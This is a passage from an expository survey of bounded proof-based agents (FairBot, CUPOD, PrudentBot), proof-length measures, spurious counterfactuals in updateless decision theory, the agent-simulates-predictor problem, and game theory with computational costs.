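Critch and colleagues call FairBot "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with a large k defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. The bounded theorem applies with p[k] as "CUPOD_k defects against CUPOD_k", since a short enough proof that CUPOD_k defects would make it defect.

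When the proof-length limit k is too small for any useful proof, two FairBots defect and two CUPODs cooperate. A large k reverses both outcomes. But a higher limit does protect CUPOD from a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't prove that such a program will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Another agent, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The theorem shows that when k is large, two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate too. Agents that choose randomly can also cooperate. If two FairBots each require a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperate with probability q themselves, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. At q = 0.9, that is at least 80%, or 81%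 if their random choices are independent.

Other pairings remain open. Critch and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. This is hard to prove because one program would have to reason about the other's search ending without a proof.

The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot that defects against programs that always cooperate. It cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues list a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

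Pudlák's results suggest how long PrudentBot's second proof would have to be. According to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, the usual theories of arithmetic can prove, in order n characters, that they contain no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer characters. Under a suitable formalisation, any such proof needs at least order n/log² n characters. To show that FairBot_n defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot_n finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which is nearly the same as showing that there is no short proof of a contradiction. PrudentBot's length limit for this proof therefore can't be much smaller than FairBot's own limit.

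### Counting lines instead of symbols

A proof's length in lines is the number of inference steps in it, however long each step is. Many logicians prefer this measure because it follows the structure of the argument. But Krajíček and Pudlák, in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, explain that a bound on lines doesn't easily give a bound on symbols. They proved a reasonable bound for logic without function symbols. With function symbols, a single line can contain very large terms, so a bound is much harder to find.

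FairBot_k's search is guaranteed to stop if k limits the number of symbols in a proof, but not if it limits the number of lines. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 1.01 × 100^k texts of at most k symbols, so FairBot_k can check them all. There can be infinitely many proofs of at most k lines. For example, if "A implies A" is an axiom for every statement A, each choice of A gives a different one-line proof. A program could still check texts in order of length until it found a proof of at most k lines, but if there were none, it might never stop.

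Whether a cleverer method exists depends on the formal system:

- Rohit Parikh showed in 1973 that, for each fixed k, an algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most k lines in a version of Peano arithmetic that treats addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers. The only function left is the one that adds 1.
- Samuel Buss proved in 1991 that no algorithm can decide this in general for the sequent calculus, a standard formalisation of first-order logic. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) notes that the result is for a particular formalisation.

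A FairBot with a line limit therefore always halts if it uses Parikh's system, but it might run forever against some opponents if it uses a system like Buss's.

Counting lines would also change the conditions of Critch's theorem. Extra digits in a number don't add lines to a proof, so the limit would no longer have to grow with log k for a proof to mention k. However, verifying a proof means checking its symbols, so a proof with a few very long lines might take many lines to verify. The assumption about the constant e could then fail, in which case Critch's theorem would not apply.

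### Gödel's claim about shorter proofs

The choice between symbols and lines also affected the history of a claim Kurt Gödel made in 1936. First-order arithmetic refers only to numbers, second-order arithmetic also refers to sets of numbers, and each further order adds sets of the previous kind. Gödel claimed that moving up one order shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. For example, some theorem of first-order arithmetic has an n-line proof in second-order arithmetic but no first-order proof of 2^n lines or fewer, and the same is true if any other computable function replaces 2^n.

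Gödel measured proof length in lines and never published a proof of his claim. According to Buss, logicians first proved it for length measured in symbols, then for lines in restricted languages. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for lines in a language with addition and multiplication as functions.

| Measure | Who proved it | Formal systems covered |
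|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Mostowski (1952); Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) | the usual formalisations of arithmetic of each order |
| Lines | Parikh (1973); Krajíček (1989) | languages whose functions each take only one input |
| Lines | Buss | Hilbert-style systems with + and · as functions, or with the language of primitive recursive arithmetic; also "weakly schematic" systems, which can take all tautologies as axioms |

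Buss proved a stronger result for lines. For some fixed k, there is a set of theorems that all have proofs of at most k lines in the higher order, but no fixed number of lines is enough to prove each of them in the lower order. This can't happen with symbols, because only finitely many theorems have proofs of at most k symbols, so their shortest proofs in the lower order have a maximum length.

A limit on the length of FairBot's proofs therefore has little meaning unless the proof system is also specified. An agent that reasons in second-order arithmetic can prove some facts about its opponent within its limit, while an agent restricted to Peano arithmetic would need a vastly higher limit to prove the same facts.

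### Counting search time

A short proof can take a long time to find. Critch and colleagues describe a search that checks every text in order, using 100 printable characters. At a billion texts a second, checking every text of up to 12 characters would take about 32 million years, and each further character multiplies the time by 100.

The bounded theorem requires only that a short enough proof exists, so search order doesn't matter when the limit is on characters. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that FairBots with practical search methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

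When time is limited, the order in which programs search for proofs can decide whether they cooperate. Suppose each program can check 10^15 texts and the proof of cooperation has 1,000 characters. A search from shortest to longest covers every text of up to seven characters and some of eight, so two programs that search this way defect. Two programs that try the right proof first cooperate. If only one program tries that proof first, the other still defects, so the first has no valid proof of cooperation to find. Each program also has to prove that its opponent's search will succeed in time, which requires information about how that search works.

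In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He thought a number of steps proportional to n or n² was possible. Buss showed that a Turing machine with any fixed number of tapes needs at least order n steps. The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would show that P = NP, which is an open question. If such a method existed, a FairBot could decide in polynomial time whether a proof exists within its character limit.

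### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that uses simulation instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice.

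The chain takes 1/ε program runs on average. If ε is 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A smaller ε means more computation but reduces what defectors gain. A program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating, which yields 3, as long as ε is at most 2/3.

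The average running time also depends on how one program runs another. If each program calls the next directly, each level takes about the same time. If each program instead simulates the next through its own interpreter, the slowdowns multiply. With ε at 0.01, even a 2% slowdown per level makes the average running time infinite, although the programs still halt with probability 1, because each level takes 2% longer than the one before but is only 1% less likely to be reached.

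Cooper and colleagues show that with three players, the method may never halt. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is 0.01, the average is 1.98, and the expected number of new simulations grows to about 926 after ten levels.

Their solution uses a random sequence that all the programs share. It fixes a number of time steps T in advance, and each program simulates the others only at earlier steps, so the process halts with probability 1. It can still be slow with three programs. An interpreter that followed their pseudocode literally would need 4^10 runs in total, or about a million, to run one program at T = 10. Many of these runs repeat the same calculation, so an interpreter that stored the results would need only 31. A limit on time would favour storing the results, but a limit on memory might not.

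Simulation has the advantage of working on programs that are hard to reason about, such as large neural networks. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can be more efficient when the search starts with arguments that collapse the circular reasoning. The two approaches are compatible, at least without limits on proof length. Oesterheld proved that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and CIMCIC. It also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, provided θ is at most 1 − ε.

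### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x, where □x means "x has a proof". When x is "everyone cooperates", the lemma applies to agents that cooperate if they can prove "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates".

The proof is short:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true, so any proof of x can be extended to a proof of "□x → x". Hence □x → □(□x → x).
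2. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x. Combining this with step 1 gives □x → x.
3. S has now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true, and x follows by assumption.

This takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. It also needs no self-referring statement like Ψ.

Suppose we add length limits, so that the agents search for a proof of at most b characters that "if everyone's cooperation has a proof of at most a characters, then everyone cooperates". Step 1 adds a few characters to a proof of length a, so b has to be slightly larger than a. The limit b also has to be large enough for the proof in step 2. If both conditions hold, the agents cooperate.

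Making b much larger than a creates a new problem, because the agent can then end up cooperating with DefectBot and getting 0. Against DefectBot, S has a short proof that not everyone cooperates. If S also had a proof of at most a characters that everyone cooperates, the two together would prove a contradiction in only slightly more than a characters. By Pudlák's upper bound, S can prove in on the order of a characters that no such contradiction exists. If b is large enough to allow this proof, the agent can show that the "if" part of its condition is false, which makes the whole condition true, so it cooperates.

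Without limits this can't happen, because S can't prove that it contains no contradictions of any length. *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that Payor's condition may define the same agent as FairBot. With limits, the two can behave differently, since FairBot_k doesn't cooperate with DefectBot at any k. Pudlák's lower bound is too weak to show that a value of b just above a is always safe.

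## The order of proof search and unequal computing power in decision theory

FairBot looks for a single proof about its opponent. A proof-based agent can also choose among several actions by proving what utility each one would yield. Such an agent acts on the first suitable proofs it finds, so the order of its search can change its choice even if every proof is valid.

### An agent that proves what each action pays

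Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program U that outputs a payoff, and the agent is a program A inside it that knows the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

A = a → U = u,

or "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". Once it has proved one such statement for every available action, it takes the action with the highest payoff.

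This is a simple version of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. If the world contains a copy of the agent or a program that predicts it, the agent can prove what its choice implies about that copy or program.

The difficulty comes from the word "if", because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent doesn't take action a, the statement "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u" is true for every u.

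### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and nothing else depends on its choice. It should take the ten. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, sets out an argument by which it takes the five. Let X be the statement "the agent takes the five", and let the agent search for proofs in Peano arithmetic:

1. The code of U shows that taking the five pays 5, and the agent finds a proof of this.
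2. Suppose X has a proof.
3. The agent can't take both, so there is also a proof that it doesn't take the ten.
4. A false condition implies anything, so there is a proof of "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0".
5. Suppose the agent finds that proof before any proof that gives the ten a different payoff. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, so X is true.
6. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X has a proof, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.
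7. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the agent takes the five.

No step contains an error. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. Researchers call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

Steps 1 and 5 of the argument move from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", which requires information about the search order. Without that information, the steps can't always be valid. If they were, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

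The measure of proof length can therefore decide whether an agent takes the five or the ten. Suppose the natural proof that the ten pays 10 has 40 lines and 1,200 characters, while the argument that it pays 0 would have 25 lines and 2,000 characters. An agent that tries proofs with fewer characters first finds the natural proof and takes the ten. The argument for 0 is then invalid because its fifth step is false. An agent that tries proofs with fewer lines first would reach the argument for 0 before the natural proof. This order makes the argument valid, so the agent takes the five. This second agent also needs a limit on characters, or it might never get through all the one-line proofs. *On the number of steps in proofs* (Krajíček, 1989) also measures proofs by the depth of their most deeply nested formula, which would give a third order.

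### Slepnev's self-fulfilling proof

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs. The agent checks the proof it receives and, if it is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action. Otherwise, the agent decides for itself what to do. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

Let X now be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5". A program Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because action 1 yields 5, and the second half is true because the agent takes no other action. So if X has a proof, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, takes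 action 1 and gets 5.

Q is malicious, but a harmless-looking search can have the same effect. Suppose U performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. The natural proof has to include that calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on what happens on that branch, so its length hardly changes. A search that begins with the actions likely to have shorter proofs could then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent would choose correctly, but still because of a spurious proof.

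### Acting against any proof of inaction

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. A sound proof system, which proves only true statements, therefore contains no such proof.

In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent takes any action that its proof system proves it won't take, and this rule removes spurious payoffs. The agent checks for such proofs with an oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately reveals whether a statement has a proof. Suppose the system proves both that taking the ten pays 10 and that taking it pays 0. Together these prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent takes it, and the system has proved something false. A sound system proves nothing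 false, so only the natural payoff, 10, has a proof.

Benson-Tilsen considered an agent that has an oracle but not this rule. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. Proof length and search time no longer matter, but the order of the list does. The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If a wrong payoff is provable, then it is also provable that the agent won't take the action. That makes every payoff on the list provable, so the agent records the first one.

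Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts the agent's choice from the true payoffs and the first payoff on each list. The table shows its predictions for the five-and-ten problem, for an agent that takes the ten if the recorded payoffs are equal.

| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

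The third agent succeeds by luck. It records a spurious payoff of 0 for the five and would take the five if ties were broken the other way.

When the agent knows the possible payoffs but not which action earns which, the only lists that guarantee the best choice all begin with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity if there is no highest. Suppose some list begins with a lower number. Consider the action whose list begins with the lowest number, or the one that loses the tie if several do. If another action pays more than that number, which is possible, the agent will never take the original action, however much it pays.

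Starting the proof search with infinite utility has the same effect as Nesov's rule. The agent can prove that an action yields infinite utility only if it can prove that it won't take that action, and it would then take such an action. Benson-Tilsen concludes that these simple agents can be sure of winning only by playing chicken.

The remedy has drawbacks. The agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that uses probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any action to which the agent assigns probability 0, but in one framework this might only force the probability to be infinitely small.

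### What the rule costs in search length

A real agent has no oracle, so it needs a limit on its search for proofs of inaction. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) bases this limit on the proofs already found. The agent first proves a payoff for every action. If the longest of these proofs has L characters, the agent looks for proofs of inaction shorter than 10^L characters, and takes the best action only if it finds none.

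Suppose the agent finds a 1,000-character spurious proof for the ten, and the natural proof has 1,010 characters. Joining them gives a proof, slightly more than 2,010 characters long, that the agent doesn't take the ten. That length is far below the limit of 10^1,000, so the agent would find this proof and take the ten after all. If the system is sound, the spurious proof therefore can't exist.

With an alphabet of 100 characters, the number of texts to check has about 2 × 10^1,000 digits. A commenter asked whether a limit of L + 1 would be enough, which multiplies the number of texts by only about 100. That limit catches any spurious proof that first establishes that the agent won't take the action, because the longer proof then contains the proof of inaction. It would miss the joined proof of 2,010 characters. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, but explained that a faster-growing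 limit makes it easier to prove that the agent behaves correctly.

Even the larger limit fails if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. A long enough calculation before the 10 is paid out could cause this. Slepnev also points out that the guarantee depends on how U is written, so replacing U with a different program that returns the same value may break it.

### Defining "what would happen if" by the shortest proof

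Spurious proofs would do less harm if there were a way to recognise them. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling a statement "if P, then Q" silly when a proof that P is false, or that Q is true, is shorter than any proof of the whole statement. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Scott Garrabrant later informally conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q is what would really happen if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where the conjecture gives the wrong answer. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof of at most n characters that doing so yields 10,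 and otherwise takes action 2.

Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 would intuitively pay 10. But there is a short proof that it pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
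4. Peano arithmetic therefore proves the supposition in step 1. Adding that supposition to its axioms gives a theory that proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. The supposition is therefore false.

This proof takes order log n characters. Peano arithmetic also proves that action 1 yields 10, because a proof can trace the agent's computation and show that the agent takes action 2. Any such proof must have more than n characters, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. If n is a trillion, the conjecture therefore strongly favours the answer 0. A version that compared the number of lines would need a separate check, because a proof of more than n characters might still have few lines.

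Step 2 of the short proof works backwards from the action to the search that caused it. This is logically valid, but someone asking what would happen under action 1 normally holds the causes of the action fixed.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a "distance" based on proof length, but a later update to the post reports a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the same idea into a variant of logical induction, using a generalisation of probability to assign definite values to what happens in impossible worlds.

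### Agent simulates predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a problem in 2010 in which extra computing power seems to leave an agent worse off. Slepnev published it the next year in *Example decision theory problem*. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent may take one box or both. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the large box, and is otherwise empty.

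| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Drescher's version, the predictor understands how the agent makes decisions but can't run the agent in full. The agent can run the predictor, so it works out what the predictor has done and treats this as fixed. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whether or not the large box is empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent too weak to run the predictor might have received $1,000,000.

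*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two proof systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and leaves the large box empty if it finds none.

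In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs of at most N characters, and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove its result. ZFC can therefore prove, in about log N characters, that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. This lets the agent prove that the prediction will match its choice. It finds no proof that either choice pays $1,001,000, proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

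The second case swaps the two searches, so the agent can now trace the predictor. If the large box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000. The agent takes both either way. ZFC can prove all this within N characters, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the agent gets $1,000. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* obtains the same reversal with oracles in place of both searches.

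Some readers thought the second case was unfair because the predictor's axioms imply that the agent's system is consistent, but the agent can't prove the same about the predictor's system. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that giving the agent a matching axiom would make both systems inconsistent. On this view, an agent with no reason to trust the predictor may be right to take both boxes.

### More time or more memory

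The cost measure also affects whether the agent can finish tracing the predictor. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pointed out that a proof that traces a computation may have to write out the tape's contents at every step. Suppose the predictor runs for a million steps and fills one new cell at each. At one line per step, the trace takes about a million lines but about 500 billion characters. An agent limited to 10 million lines could finish it, while one limited to 10 billion characters could not, at least by this method. If the predictor used only 1,000 cells, the trace would take about a billion characters and fit within both limits.

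"More computing power" is ambiguous when one party has more time and the other has more memory. Suppose the agent has a trillion steps and a million memory cells, while the predictor has a billion steps and 100 million cells. The agent has more power measured in steps but less measured in memory. If each uses all its time and memory, neither can directly simulate the other, because the agent would run out of memory and the predictor would run out of time.

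The agent could save memory by recomputing results. Ryan Williams's theorem implies that simulating a billion steps might need only some fixed multiple of about 170,000 cells, but the recomputation could take far more than a trillion steps. If the agent can't complete the simulation, the argument for taking both boxes no longer applies, though the agent might still predict the predictor with a shorter proof. To justify taking one box, the agent also needs a proof, or at least good evidence, that the prediction will match its choice.

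### Proposed repairs

One repair is to let the agent reason about the length of its own proofs. A reader of *Example decision theory problem* asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some limit leads to only $1,000. It could then prefer a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000. This repair would require a different design, because Slepnev's agent had no rule for ignoring a proof it had already found.

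Another repair is policy selection, one of the approaches listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. The agent thinks briefly, chooses a rule for responding to whatever it learns later, and follows it. If the predictor can run for a billion steps and the agent chooses its rule after a million, the predictor can simulate that stage in full and see that the rule is to take one box. The agent then gets $1,000,000. If the agent waits to choose its rule until it has simulated the predictor, the original problem returns.

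The agent must also know enough at that early stage to trust the predictor. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't prove that a predictor with stronger axioms is reliable, however it divides its time. A logical inductor can learn this from experience, but its probabilities aren't guaranteed to be accurate on any particular day, so they may still be inaccurate when the agent has to choose its rule.

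Policy selection needs a cutoff late enough for the agent to have sensible beliefs and early enough for the predictor to simulate the agent up to that point. Which cutoffs work depends on the machines the agent and predictor run on. If the predictor's machine needs t² steps to simulate t steps of the agent's, simulating a million steps takes a trillion, and a predictor limited to a billion can't finish.

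## Agents that pay for their own computation

An agent that pays for computation instead of facing a limit can think for as long as it likes, but a sensible one stops when further thinking would cost more than it is worth. The choice of what to charge for can determine whether two selfish agents cooperate and what an observer concludes about a person's goals.

### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which a player sees a large odd number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so its optimal strategy is to work out the answer however large the number is. Most people would decline if working out the answer cost more than the extra $1 it would win.

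To allow for this, Halpern and Pass define machine games, in which each player chooses a Turing machine instead of a move. The machine reads the player's private information and some random bits, and outputs a move. A complexity function gives each machine a cost on each input, such as its running time, its memory use or the length of its program. Player i's utility is

u_i(t, a, c),

where t lists the players' private information, a their moves and c the costs of all their machines. A player can therefore care about a rival's costs as well, for example by wanting only to be faster. As usual, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Players pay to run a program but not to find the best one.

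Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this framework can explain almost any behavior. Any computable strategy becomes an equilibrium if every other strategy has a high enough computational cost. The predictions therefore depend on the cost measure, which has to be plausible for independent reasons.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose a program that always plays the same move costs 1, while a program that randomises costs 2. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well on average as randomising and costs 1 less, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by switching to a different move, so the game has no equilibrium.

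The equilibrium can also disappear without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and the machine's only source of randomness is a fair coin. After T tosses, the probability of any outcome is a whole number divided by 2^T, so it can't be exactly 1/3. A player can toss twice, assign one move to each of three results and start again on the fourth, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. Because randomising exactly sometimes takes more than 10,000 steps, it has a positive expected cost, and again there is no equilibrium.

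A machine with a three-sided die could choose a move in one step without penalty, which would restore the equilibrium. Polynomial equivalence does not account for this kind of difference between machines. The difference hardly matters in practice here, because a player who gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock is almost impossible to exploit. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs and can randomise among them without penalty, even if they are still penalised for running the programs.

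### The cost of counting to 100

Counting has a larger effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike FairBot, the players can't read each other's code, but they play 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by 0.9^m, so later rounds matter less.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two players who use it get about 27 each, while two who always defect get about 9 each. But if computation is free, tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. A player gains by defecting in round 100, the last round, because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Since both will defect in round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round.

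Defecting only in round 100 gains 2 × 0.9^100, or about 0.00005. To do this, the player must track the round number, whereas tit-for-tat needs only the opponent's last move, which the game supplies as input. If using any further memory reduces the player's payoff by 0.0001, counting rounds is not worthwhile.

A program without memory can't tell which round is the last. If it sometimes defects after seeing the opponent cooperate, it is as likely to do so in round 2 as in round 100. Defecting in round 2 gains 1.62, but the opponent's retaliation leaves the player about 0.57 worse off overall, so tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove this for harsher payoffs with the same last-round gain of 2. Their proof covers games of N rounds with a discount factor δ above 0.5, whenever the memory charge is at least 2δ^N.

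If players pay for something else, such as multiplications, and can count for free, the gain of 0.00005 is available again and cooperation unravels. A charge of 0.0001 can thus raise payoffs from 9 to 27, although it doesn't guarantee the better outcome, because always defecting is still an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass suggest testing whether remembering the round number has a cost for people by showing them a counter of the rounds left. If the counter changed how they played, that would suggest it does.

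The charge has to be much larger in a short game, since the last-round gain over 10 rounds is about 0.70. Without discounting, the gain is 2 however long the game is, so the memory charge has to grow with the number of rounds. How fast it grows depends on the unit of memory. A counter for N rounds takes about log₂ N bits, or about N states in a machine whose only memory is its current state. At 0.1 per unit, the charge for a counter exceeds 2 after about 20 rounds if the unit is a state, but only after about a million rounds if it is a bit.

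### Limiting states and charging for them

Game theorists had earlier modelled players as finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, each assigned a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Its size is its number of states.

Abraham Neyman limited the number of states in each player's strategy in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He gives the exact result in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives both players within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. The limits can therefore be far above the T states needed to count the rounds. According to Halpern and Pass, players in such equilibria must remember a short history of random moves, which requires many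 states. They doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the strategies are so complicated.

Neyman's result still holds after a polynomial change in the limit, since T³ and T⁶ both qualify for a large enough k. It doesn't survive a switch from counting states to counting bits, because a machine with T² bits of memory has 2^(T²) states. Neyman shows that once the limits on states exceed a certain exponential in T, the original equilibria return, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection.

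Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead penalizes the number of states in a player's automaton, in a game that never ends. Players care first about their average payoff and use the number of states only to break ties. Even this weak penalty undermines tit-for-tat, which has two states in Rubinstein's model, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other and never enter the defecting state, so each can delete it without lowering its own payoff, but a player without that state can't retaliate and is easy to exploit.

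Halpern and Pass count tit-for-tat as a one-state program because their machine can choose its move directly from the opponent's last move. In Rubinstein's automata, the move depends only on the current state, so tit-for-tat needs two states, while unconditional cooperation needs only one in either model. The extra state is enough to change whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

Rubinstein's solution also requires that neither player wants to change automata partway through the game. This makes full cooperation impossible, so the players either always defect or settle into a cycle in which exactly one of them cooperates at a time. Each player regularly uses its defecting states during the cycle, so these can also serve as a threat without requiring extra states. With Rubinstein's payoffs, taking equal turns gives each player an average of 1 per round, while full cooperation would give 2.

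*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players choose an automaton only once. Cooperation then becomes possible again. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) explains that the players can begin with a long period of mutual defection before cooperating. The players use the punishing states during this period, so neither can delete them at the outset.

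Hernández and Solan also replace the tie-breaking rule with an actual cost for each state. Under the old rule, a player would switch to a vastly larger automaton to gain one cent. If the cost per state is small but positive and players can choose their automata at random, equilibria can approach any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the opponent could hold them to with a fixed move.

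*Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* (1996) makes the most direct comparison of two penalties on computation, using simulations. The simulated populations began by defecting but frequently learned to cooperate. Penalizing the size of the automaton destroyed this cooperation, but penalizing how often it switched states did not. A possible reason is that when two tit-for-tat players cooperate, neither leaves its first state, so the unused punishment state adds to the automaton's size but not to its number of switches.

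### The best program for a given machine

While these games use computational costs to predict how players behave, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses them to define what an AI designer should aim for. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best move, but no real computer can always find it in time. The paper therefore proposes a "machine-dependent standard of rationality". A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if no other program that runs on M has a higher expected utility in the given environments.

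The main example is a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. It can run several procedures, each with a running time t and an expected quality q. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the result's value by c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. When the deadline is uncertain, running a quick procedure before a slower one can help.

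Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and when it does, the sorter uses the best answer it has.

| Program | Expected quality on the original machine | On a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |

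Doubling the speed of the machine reverses the ranking, so bounded optimality in this strict sense doesn't survive even a constant speed-up.

Russell and Subramanian also define a looser, asymptotic version. A program qualifies if there is some fixed k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, running it on a machine k times as fast gives results at least as good as any other program achieves on the original machine. A similar definition uses k times as much memory. In the example, the 7-second procedure would need a machine only about 9% faster to match the best program on the original machine.

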